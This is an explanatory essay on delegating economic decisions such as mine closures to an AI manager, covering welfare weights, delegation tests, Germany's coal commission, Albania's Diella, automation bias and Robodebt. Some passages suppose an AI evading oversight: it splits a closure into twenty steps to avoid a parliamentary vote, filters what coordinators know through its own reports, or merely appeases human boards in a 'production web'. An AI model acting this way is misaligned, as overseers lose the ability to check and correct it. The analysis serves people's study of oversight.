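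Supporters of AI rule can reasonably reply that the miners never consented to elected government either, and that no government has ever had consent if consent requires everybody to agree. The miners would lose a referendum on the closure by a hundred votes to one, and being outvoted by a million neighbours may feel no better to them than having an AI decide.

Defenders of democracy usually answer that the miners at least have an equal say. But people would also have an equal say under an AI manager, because none of them would have any. Niko Kolodny has argued that democracy is justified by the importance of not being subordinate to other people. An AI manager might do rather well by that standard, since a miner who resents taking orders from ministers and mine owners may not mind taking them from a machine, just as a farmer doesn't feel subordinate to the weather. This works only if no person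 controls the machine. As long as a company trains the AI manager and a ministry sets its weights, the miners are subject to the people who do so, though those people are harder to see.

Critics of handover therefore also need to show that taking part in decisions matters in itself, or that it is dangerous to stop taking part. The danger is easier to show. Miners who lose a vote can look for allies, publicise what has happened to them and raise the matter again at the next election, and governments learn of many of their mistakes this way. Self-determination in this sense is a continuing power to change course, which people can have without ever having signed anything. Raz's exception for choices that people should make themselves could cover this power, if the exception extends to choices they make together.

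One voter has only a tiny share of that power, and she might sensibly trade it for better clinics. But handing the decisions to an AI would also take away her neighbour's share, which she can't trade.

### The handover dispute of 2026

In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The proposal, *AI 2040*, is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China put nearly all advanced chips in data centres that each side can inspect. They let AI improve until it matches the most brilliant humans, pause there, and set the AIs to work on alignment.

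The scenario includes a handover to AIs, though it is narrower than one to Alexander's "God". Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people would give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government in about 2040, once they were very certain the AIs were fully aligned. Humans would keep the "policy layer". A president would still run the country from day to day, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This is meant to guard against badly behaved humans, who would be the remaining danger once AIs are aligned.

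Closing a mine would presumably count as policy, so humans would decide it. But if closures led to riots that threatened the treaty with China, someone would have to decide whether mining was still a matter of policy. In practice, that would be whoever had the final say over sovereignty. People in the scenario also receive a dividend from AI-driven growth, which reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. The miners would hardly miss their wages, but they could no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike.

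The timetable also makes consent difficult, because voters would have to understand and accept a permanent transfer of power soon after experts became confident that it was safe. Other critics want a much longer delay. The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, which one supporter describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. In the online discussion, an AI Futures Project author wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant wanted to use the time to make humans more intelligent, and compared going ahead without doing so to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired.

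By November the heads of AI companies had joined the argument. Madison Mills of Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei responded that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026).

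The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the closest thing to a contrary statement he could find was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts the company fully approved. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, quotes a 2023 Anthropic slide that envisions a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Williams (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh counts Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, among those who expect a handoff. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the idea.

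Both sides can cite Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It raises the possibility of an economy of AI systems that would distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding, which is close to an AI manager. But Amodei offered this as one of several possibilities and warned that all of them might have serious problems. His rivals compete with Anthropic, so their statements also deserve some caution, and Mowshowitz suspects that much of the criticism originates at OpenAI.

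On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, issued a statement titled "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI". He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Such an agreement would rule out Alexander's "God", but it would not settle which humans should be in control, since an AI controlled by a junta is also under human control.

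Mowshowitz thinks such declarations avoid the real problem. He believes every alternative to handover that he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. He praises a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI monitoring to keep humans in control and aligned AIs to hold misaligned ones in check. But the proposal needs a limit on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", who suggests that human control might not last because organisations that commit themselves to AI have done best, and so end up giving more of themselves to it whatever their original goals.

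Mowshowitz may be right about what can last, though he says only that there is "no alternative that I know of". But being impossible to remove doesn't give a ruler the right to rule, and Mowshowitz, who calls for a better plan, doesn't suggest that it does. His claim is also about superintelligence. A government could use a much weaker AI to compare its mines and still decide on the closures itself.

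### Whether closing an industry is a task

In his response to Axios, Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear at the extremes. A car that finds the route to a destination its passenger chose is not governing her. Closing an industry could count as either, depending on what the AI was instructed to do.

| Instruction | What the AI manager chooses | Task or government? |
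|---|---|---|
| Shut the mine that parliament has voted to close, as cheaply as possible | Dates, equipment and the order of work | Task |
| Cut mining subsidies by €200 million, but keep unemployment below 8% in every town | Which mines close, within limits that people have set | Some of each |
| Maximise aggregate welfare | Which industries close and, unless someone has fixed the weights, whose losses count most | Government |

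Each of these is an order from a human, so following orders isn't enough to make the AI manager's work a task. How far the order already settles who will lose matters more. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to go to the station hasn't authorised it to knock down a row of houses, even if that would get a million later drivers there faster.

The instruction to "maximise aggregate welfare" would settle much more if parliament had also fixed the measure of welfare, the formula and the weights. But parliament would still have voted without knowing that the formula would close this particular mine. Taxpayers can work out roughly what they will owe under a new income tax, but hardly anyone could work out from a value of e which towns would lose their industry. Even the miners' own representative might have voted for the formula. A vote on the formula gives the AI manager some right to act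 on the result, but much less than a vote on the closure would.

AIs doing ordinary tasks can together have the same effect as an order to close the mine. If one AI sets rail freight charges, another prices business loans and a third allocates electricity, the mine can lose its trains, credit and power even though each system does what its owners intended. By Amodei's distinction, each system has completed a task and none has governed anybody, but the mine has closed without a vote or hearing at which the miners could have objected.

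## Procedures for setting the weights

The miners can have a vote or a hearing only if someone decides, before the AI manager starts work, what they may vote on and who must hear them. Several other decisions must be made in advance, and any of them can change what happens to the mine.

| What to settle | How it affects the mine example |
|---|---|
| The measure of welfare | If a million people gain €200 each, closure gains €50 million in money but loses several hundred points of life satisfaction |
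| The welfare weights | Under a plain sum, a weight above 4/3 on the miners keeps the mine open |
| The floors | A floor of 5 rules out a closure that leaves the miners at 4, but a floor of 3 doesn't |
| The compensation rule | Replacing the miners' pay costs €150 million a year, and making up for the loss of work as well costs €229 million |
| The right of appeal | Someone must hear the miners before the closure, with access to the forecast |
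| The power to stop | Once the pumps are off and the tunnels have flooded, an order to reopen comes too late |

A floor is a limit on what the manager may do in pursuit of a larger total. It still looks for the highest aggregate welfare, W, but only among plans that leave everybody at or above some level f:

maximise W, subject to uᵢ ≥ f for every person i

Taken literally, the rule fails if even one person is below f and no plan can lift them to it. A workable version forbids the manager to push anyone below f. This protects the miners no matter how many other people would gain, which no fixed weight can do. The manager could still close the mine if it paid the miners enough to stay at 5. Under the UK Treasury's formula, raising a miner with an income of €15,000 a year from 4 to 5 with cash alone would cost about €10,000 a year, or €100 million a year for all 10,000 miners.

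Appeals are easy to design badly. Suppose a miner proves that closing the mine would lower his welfare to 2 points, not 4. The miners' total loss rises from 30,000 points to 30,002, and the mine still closes. An individual appeal can change his compensation but almost never the closure. To prevent the closure, the miners would need to appeal as a group and challenge the forecast of everyone else's gains, on which the result mostly depends.

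### Writing the goal down

Mökander and Schroeder (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* that having to settle so much has one advantage. They imagine a state whose AI keeps adjusting taxes to reduce economic inequality, trying out policies on taxpayers and learning from the results. Before the AI can start, policymakers have to turn the goal into a formula, choose which taxes and exemptions it may change, and decide which data it may use.

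A minister can promise to be fair to mining towns without saying what anyone else should give up for them, but an optimiser needs that trade-off expressed as a number. If the government has to publish a weight of 1.2 on miners' welfare, the opposition can ask why it isn't 1.5, which would keep the mine open. Mökander and Schroeder point out that voters can argue about the principle even if they don't understand how the system works.

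They also see two limits to this. The system gives no value to anything outside its formula and constraints, so one goal can crowd out others that people care about. By learning how people respond, it may also change what they want, and so shape the goals it was supposed to serve. Transparency rules wouldn't fix either problem, because the system could cause both while following exactly what the government had published.

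Mökander and Schroeder argue that people tolerate existing laws partly because officials apply them unevenly. An inspector might give a failing mine another six months because he knows the miners' families. If a machine applied every rule to the letter, people might realise that they had never much liked the rules. That could be a reason to rewrite them, but it is also a reason to test a published formula on a few cases before applying it to a whole economy.

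### What a parliament can delegate

A parliament could write the formula, but it can't debate every mill and fishery, so it has to delegate some of the work. In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker (2023), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, gives tests for when a legislature may hand power to an independent agency, a public body that politicians don't direct from day to day. The public should broadly agree on the agency's purpose. Politicians should have a problem of credible commitment, meaning they would be tempted to break a promise the country gains from keeping. The agency should make no big choices about distribution or basic values, such as those in tax and social security.

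| Test | Central bank setting interest rates | AI manager closing mines |
|---|---|---|
| Settled purpose | Most people want low, stable inflation | People disagree about whether a larger total justifies the miners' loss |
| Commitment problem | Ministers may want a boom before an election | Ministers may keep a loss-making mine open in a marginal seat |
| No big distributional choices | Disputed | Fails, because the manager chooses who loses |

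Ministers protect failing industries to win votes, which is a reason to take decisions about closures away from them. But under Tucker's scheme, a power that can't meet the tests should stay under political control, even if an agency would use it better. He does see the lost welfare as a drawback when a power could meet the tests and politicians keep it anyway. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* also notes that he wants more protection from politics for the bodies that keep the financial system stable.

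The economist Alan Blinder asked in 1997 whether governments should hand tax policy to a body like a central bank. The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* answers that the public doesn't want independent agencies to make big distributional choices. It also concedes that politics and administration can't be neatly separated, and that only politics can settle the boundary between them. Parliament would therefore have to decide for itself which closures count as "big". It might require its own vote on any closure that would lower the life satisfaction of more than 500 people by a full point. The AI manager could avoid that vote by shrinking a mine in twenty steps, so the limit would have to apply to the combined effect of all its decisions on one town over, say, ten years.

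Central banks themselves may fail the distributional test, since a rise in interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that a strict ban on distributional choices would end central bank independence, which would be as undesirable as leaving the distributive effects unchecked. This is a good objection to an absolute ban, but it only weakly supports letting an AI manager make such choices. A rate rise spreads its costs over millions of borrowers, and the bank can cut rates again within months. Closing the mine puts nearly all of the loss on 10,000 people whom the manager can list by name.

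Tucker also says that when the legislature delegates, it should debate the objective in public and then set one clear enough to monitor. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, adds that politicians need a plan for monitoring the agency and should object publicly if they decide it is failing. It warns that when Congress gives an agency conflicting goals, it only moves the problem elsewhere.

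If the manager's order were to "maximise aggregate welfare", members of parliament would have no good way to tell whether it was failing. They can judge a central bank by an inflation figure that comes out every month, but ordinary surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish a welfare gain of 0.04 points from one of 0.03. Parliament could monitor a narrower order, such as one to cut mining subsidies by €200 million without letting any miner's income fall by more than a fifth.

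The United States has used a halfway arrangement to close military bases. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, independent commissions drew up lists of closures. Congress could reject a whole list but couldn't remove individual bases, so no member could save only the bases in their own district. Congress never rejected a list, and more than 350 installations closed. An AI manager could draft a similar list of mines to close, using criteria set by parliament, and leave the decision to politicians. Members would still need to understand what they were approving.

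### Germany's coal commission

Germany let the people affected negotiate its exit from coal power. In June 2018, when coal supplied more than a third of the country's electricity, the government appointed a Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment to plan the phase-out. Its 28 voting members included trade unionists, employers, energy companies, environmental campaigners, scientists and residents of coal regions. Three members of parliament took part without a vote.

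In January 2019 Germany's coal commission recommended, by 27 votes to 1, that the last coal plant should close by the end of 2038, and that a review in 2032 should consider whether it could close by 2035. Coal capacity would fall to 30 gigawatts by 2022 and 17 by 2030. The coal regions would get €40 billion over 20 years. There would be no compulsory redundancies, and older workers would receive payments until their pensions began.

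The members settled the dates, the compensation and a floor for the workers without agreeing how much a miner's loss counts against anyone else's gain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. It is an awkward case for Mökander and Schroeder's argument, because a union leader and a climate campaigner might never have reached a deal if they had first had to name a welfare weight. However, the deal covers only coal. An AI manager could treat its dates and payments as constraints, but they would give it little guidance on what to do with a shipyard.

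The deal was also expensive. Brown coal, the main concern in the regions, employed about 20,000 people directly. The regional money comes to €100,000 a year for each of those jobs, nearly seven times what a miner loses in the mine example. However, it goes to projects in the regions, not to the workers. The groups represented in the negotiations did well from the deal. Taxpayers in the rest of Germany had no representative of their own, and people in poor countries who suffer from climate change depended on the environmental groups to speak for them.

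Hannelore Wodtke, who represented people in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, who risked losing their homes to a mine, cast the only vote against the package. The environmental groups voted for it but recorded their objection to the 2038 deadline, which they thought was far too late. In January 2020, eight former members accused the government of breaking the compromise, partly because it planned to let a new coal plant, Datteln 4, open. Parliament passed the exit law that July, with the 2038 deadline and €4.35 billion for the two main brown coal companies, RWE and LEAG.

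Later events changed parts of the plan. In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning coal in the Rhineland by 2030. The deal saved several villages but not the hamlet of Lützerath, which police cleared of protesters in January 2023. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, the government temporarily brought back some reserve coal plants. Coal's share of electricity still fell to just over a fifth by 2024. The coalition that took office in 2025 kept 2038 as the final date for the coal phase-out. Economists have complained that some of the regional money pays for local amenities and does little to create new industries.

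The bargain has mostly held through a war and two changes of government, probably because so many groups had something to lose by reopening it. But negotiation is slow, and it favours people who are already organised, like the miners in the example, who could send a union. Workers scattered over a thousand small shops might have nobody to represent them.

### Voting on the mine

A vote counts everyone, whether or not they are organised, but the miners would do worse in a vote than in a negotiation. Self-interested voters would close the mine by a hundred to one, even if they each gained very little and the miners lost a great deal. To save it, the miners would need 495,001 of their neighbours to vote against their own interests.

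An AI that learned its policy from votes would have the same problem. Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind built a small system of this kind, described in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four people played an online investment game. One received ten coins, and the others often received fewer. Each decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them. After trying two rules, the players voted on which one to use again.

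The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that won votes from these imitation players, and tested it on new people against three rules that humans had designed. To see how those rules differ, suppose a rich player puts in five of his ten coins and three poorer players each put in their only two. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

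| Human-designed rule | Rich player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | about 66% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | about 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | about 57% |

The AI's rule resembled the last of these, since it paid people according to the share of their coins they put in. But it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half. It therefore partly offset the unequal start and also punished free riders.

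This was an impressive result for 2022, and many people would call the rule fair. But it won because most voters gained from it. Koster and colleagues warned of the tyranny of the majority and wrote that they weren't proposing government by AI. Their rich player could at least get more back by giving more, but a miner has no such option. In the mine example, a system trained to win votes would always close the mine.

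In a follow-up published in 2025, Koster and colleagues trained an AI to share out a common resource that survived only if people paid some of it back. The AI gave generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who had kept everything. The researchers then studied what it had learned and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the AI's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a parliament to understand the rules it adopts, though the stakes in the experiment were again small.

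A vote would treat the miners better if people voted on the floor before they knew which industries would shrink. Keeping 10,000 miners at a floor of 5 costs €100 million a year, or €100 for each of the million winners. If everyone had the same 1 in 101 chance of being among the losers, a promise of €10,000 a year if they lost would be worth €99 a year on average, almost exactly its price. People who insure their houses accept worse terms, so a cautious majority might well vote for the floor out of self-interest.

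This works only while people are uncertain. Once the AI manager has forecast which industries will shrink, a dentist knows she is safe and has no selfish reason to pay. The better the forecasts, the sooner the vote has to happen. After the vote, the miners need a protection that a majority can't take away when compensation is due, such as a constitutional right that courts enforce. Many constitutions already give property owners a right to compensation if the state takes their land or buildings, so the mine's owner may have a legal claim that the miners lack.

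### Asking the public what AI should aim at

In a citizens' assembly, a government picks members of the public by lot, gives them evidence and time to consider it, and asks for a recommendation. People who vote on a closure, by contrast, don't have to listen to anyone before they vote. No country has set the objectives of an economic AI through a citizens' assembly, but AI companies have asked the public how their chatbots should behave.

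In 2025, OpenAI ran one of the larger trials. More than 1,000 people from different countries read contentious prompts, ranked several possible answers to each and gave their reasons. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes, adopted some and declined or postponed others.

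Public opinion did change a written objective, but the participants worked alone and never had to answer anyone who disagreed with them. OpenAI chose the questions and had the final say on the changes. This process may be acceptable for deciding how a chatbot behaves, since people can stop using it, but it would be a poor way to decide what happens to a town.

An earlier trial by Anthropic came closer to the miners' problem. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on tests of ability. The participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept only principles that both groups supported. One principle it dropped would have had AI put personal responsibility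 and individual liberty above collective welfare. Keeping only agreed principles, like Korinek and Balwit's proposal to follow only agreed preferences, leaves out the disputed question that an AI manager most needs answered.

Discussion might narrow the gap. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2024 on an AI mediator that reads people's opinions, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after criticism. In tests with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The revised statements took some account of the minority's objections. But participants had only their opinions at stake, and a miner may be less willing to compromise over his job.

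An assembly would also need a question that ordinary people can answer, and few people have a view on whether e should be 1 or 2. Health economists sometimes ask instead how many people would have to benefit a little to justify a large loss to one person. Suppose the members of an assembly think it wrong to take 3 points from one miner so that 100 people can gain 0.04 each, but would accept it for 200 people. The gains total 4 points in the first case and 8 in the second, so the members are giving miners a weight of between 4/3 and 8/3. That is enough to keep this mine open, and parliament could debate the range before adopting it. Members might answer differently if the question named a nurse or a banker, and it would be worth finding that out before building the weight into an AI manager.

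### Albania's virtual minister

Albania gave an AI a government title with hardly any of this settled. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, a virtual minister for artificial intelligence, and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's e-Albania website. Fortune (2025) reported that Albania developed it with Microsoft.

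Diella's legal basis is thin. The president's decree naming the new ministers leaves it out, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The virtual minister appears only in an earlier decree appointing Rama, where Article 2 makes him responsible for setting it up and for how it functions. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, said his party would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The speaker cut off the parliamentary session at 25 minutes, and parliament then passed the cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes while the opposition boycotted the vote.

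Rama has since described a much smaller role. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said, quoted in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. Shehu (2026) wrote in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was still technically a chatbot in February 2026. Anila Bisha, an actor, had licensed her face and voice for the website's assistant and says nobody told her they would be used for a minister. She is suing Rama, the Council of Ministers, the state's digital agency and a private company for €1 million.

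Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the digital agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. But the case shows why the people who build and run a system need as much checking as the system. A dishonest official who chose the data or wrote the instructions could corrupt a tender even if the software were impartial.

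Diella still had the title of minister in November 2026. That month, Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reported for the public broadcaster that "Minister Diella" had presented a new system of central purchasing. Rama said Diella would oversee the process, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes a process in which technology supports every stage and people still make the decisions.

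If that is accurate, Albania's AI has a minister's title while the prime minister keeps the power and answers for the results, which is roughly the reverse of Asimov's Byerley and his Machine. Voters can remove Rama, but a company that loses a contract has less recourse, because in August the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and a bidder can't easily challenge a decision without knowing what part the software played.

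## Why human coordinators can lose control

The coordinators of an AI manager could end up in the opposite position to Albania's prime minister, keeping their offices, staff and legal right to refuse while the AI manager in practice decided which industries closed.

A coordinator has effective control over a decision if she can understand it, change it and stop it. Besides understanding the decision, she needs a workable alternative, enough time, the authority to refuse, and the ability to withstand the consequences of refusing. Any of these five conditions can fail in the mine example.

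| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The coordinator can read the forecast but can't tell whether a million people would gain 0.04 points each or 0.03 |
| An alternative | Nobody outside the AI manager has worked out another plan for the mine |
| Time | The order takes effect in thirty days, and an independent forecast takes six months |
| Authority | She may delay the order, but the finance ministry can overrule her |
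| A bearable cost | The government has already promised the mine's subsidy to clinics and buses, so a refusal means cancelling them |

A coordinator who can block a closure but doesn't understand it would be guessing, and might stop good closures and let bad ones through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar two-part test. The system's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people in charge, and it should be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The coordinator's signature on a closure order meets neither requirement if she would have signed any order.

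### Relying on the AI manager's own reports

Most of what a coordinator knew about the mine would come from the AI manager. It would write the forecast, choose which plans to compare with closure and, a few years later, report how the closure had gone. Suppose the manager forecasts a gain of 0.04 points for each of the million people, but the real gain turns out to be 0.025. The closure then loses 5,000 points a year instead of gaining 10,000. Ordinary surveys couldn't reveal the mistake, and a follow-up report that used the same model would repeat it, even if the manager didn't intend to deceive anyone.

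A second AI could check the first. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who review an AI's decisions in government may come to need more AI to do it. The value of a second AI's check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each system misjudges one closure in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same closure only one time in a hundred. If they learned from the same data and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong one time in ten. Coordinators would also want some information that no AI had processed, such as the tax office's wage records or a report from an inspector who had visited the town.

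### Deferring to automated advice

Even a coordinator with good information of her own may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

Ben Green reviewed the evidence on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), before today's AI agents existed. He concluded that in the great majority of studies, people could not provide the oversight that the rules required. He also argued that such rules can do harm, because a human reviewer makes an algorithm seem safer than it is, and the officials and companies who chose it then face less blame when it goes wrong.

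The international report describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. For a coordinator, refusing a proposal would take much more effort than approving it. She could approve the mine's closure with a click, but to refuse it she might have to write a counter-proposal and defend it to the finance minister.

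*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used specialists on tasks that fitted their own work. Coordinators would also be specialists, but they would be judging predictions, and the survey suggests that the difficulty of predictive tasks can make the bias worse.

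A government could measure the problem in its own staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes one method. People answer before seeing the system's advice, and researchers count how often wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design to compare the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants classified aircraft and received recommendations, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. Coordinators could take the same kind of test with old closure plans, a few of them deliberately bad. If they accepted the bad plans just as often from a human colleague, they would be deferring to advice in general, and removing the AI would not solve the problem.

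### Too many decisions and too little practice

Suppose the AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day and 20 reviewers split them evenly. Each reviewer gets 100, or 4.8 minutes per decision in an eight-hour day without breaks. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task, so haste may not make every reviewer defer more to the AI. But 4.8 minutes is too short to call the mine and check the figures.

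If a serious review takes two hours, the 20 reviewers can check 80 of the manager's 2,000 daily decisions, or 4%. Reviewing everything would take 500 people. If the reviewers chose their 80 at random and 20 of the day's decisions were bad, they would find fewer than one bad decision a day on average, and none on about 44% of days. After a few weeks they would have a fair idea of how often the manager went wrong, but about 96% of its bad decisions would already have taken effect.

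A growing number of decisions pushes coordinators to stop approving each one and instead only set objectives and review overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this position "over the loop". Coordinators in this position could see that aggregate welfare had risen without learning that the mine had closed.

People who approve decisions all day also stop getting practice at making them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible case of this among 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a controlled trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. A coordinator would probably get less practice than these doctors, who still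 did some examinations unaided.

Kulveit and colleagues think skills could also fade before AI takes over. When employers and workers expect machines to do a job soon, both invest less in training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson writes that AI could cut the wage bill for administration and so lead to larger organisations directed by fewer people. A ministry that dismissed its junior analysts would save their salaries but have nobody learning to replace its coordinators.

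### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia lost effective control of a far simpler system. From 2015 to 2019, its Department of Human Services used a scheme later known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme relied on data matching and division, not AI. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on it in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

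Benefits in Australia depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread those totals evenly across the fortnights they covered. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then calculate that she had undeclared income and owed money.

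Before Robodebt, the department also compared tax and benefit records, but officers examined the results. Each year they took about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and sometimes they had to do so for work done five years earlier. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

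In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) adds that, in the same year, Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount its staff calculated by hand. A Social Services official strongly advised against the plan in January 2015. Officials then removed the mention of averaging from the proposal, and the cabinet approved it.

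Outside checks did little better at first. The country's main welfare organisation complained to the minister in December 2016. Several members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but Human Services corrected only those cases and continued the scheme. Social Services misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, by concealing critical information about the 2014 advice. His 2017 report found the debts accurate on the available information, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that the scheme was unlawful, but Social Services left that advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, after two recipients had sued and its own Solicitor-General had advised against the practice.

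The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* states that the scheme was supposed to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. That is a net loss of about A$565 million, the figure the minister gave in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The worst harm was the loss of life. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the royal commission, which was confident that there were other such deaths.

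A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Human checks on each case would have prevented most of the false debts. But humans ran the scheme throughout, and some of them understood what was wrong with it. Most of them lacked the authority to stop it, and those who could have stopped it had promised savings that depended on it. The court cases finally forced a decision because they could proceed without the department's consent.

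The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them, and a body to audit them. These measures would also help with an AI manager, but a miner would find it harder to disprove a forecast than a student would to disprove a Robodebt debt, since her payslips would be enough.

### Competition and the production web

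A company that slows down its AI may lose ground to rivals, a risk the Australian government would not have faced by stopping Robodebt. In a story from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), software companies sell AI assistants that help managers make profitable decisions. The assistants soon do most of the managers' work, and then most other jobs. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster, and companies that insist on human staff eventually automate or go bankrupt.

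Eventually the automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply each other without outside help. Critch and Russell call this network a production web. The companies still have human boards, but these can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs. Even in the best case, switching it off leads to decades of economic disruption.

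One objection is that the story doesn't explain where the owners' interests disappear. An AI that really serves its company's shareholders will compete hard, but it will also pay the profits to people who want food and clean water. It should warn the board if the company is heading for disaster. Looking after the owners shouldn't cost much either, since a company can reinvest nearly all its income and still set a little aside for them. On this view, the story rests on an unstated assumption that the AIs are misaligned, and that misalignment, rather than competition, causes the result.

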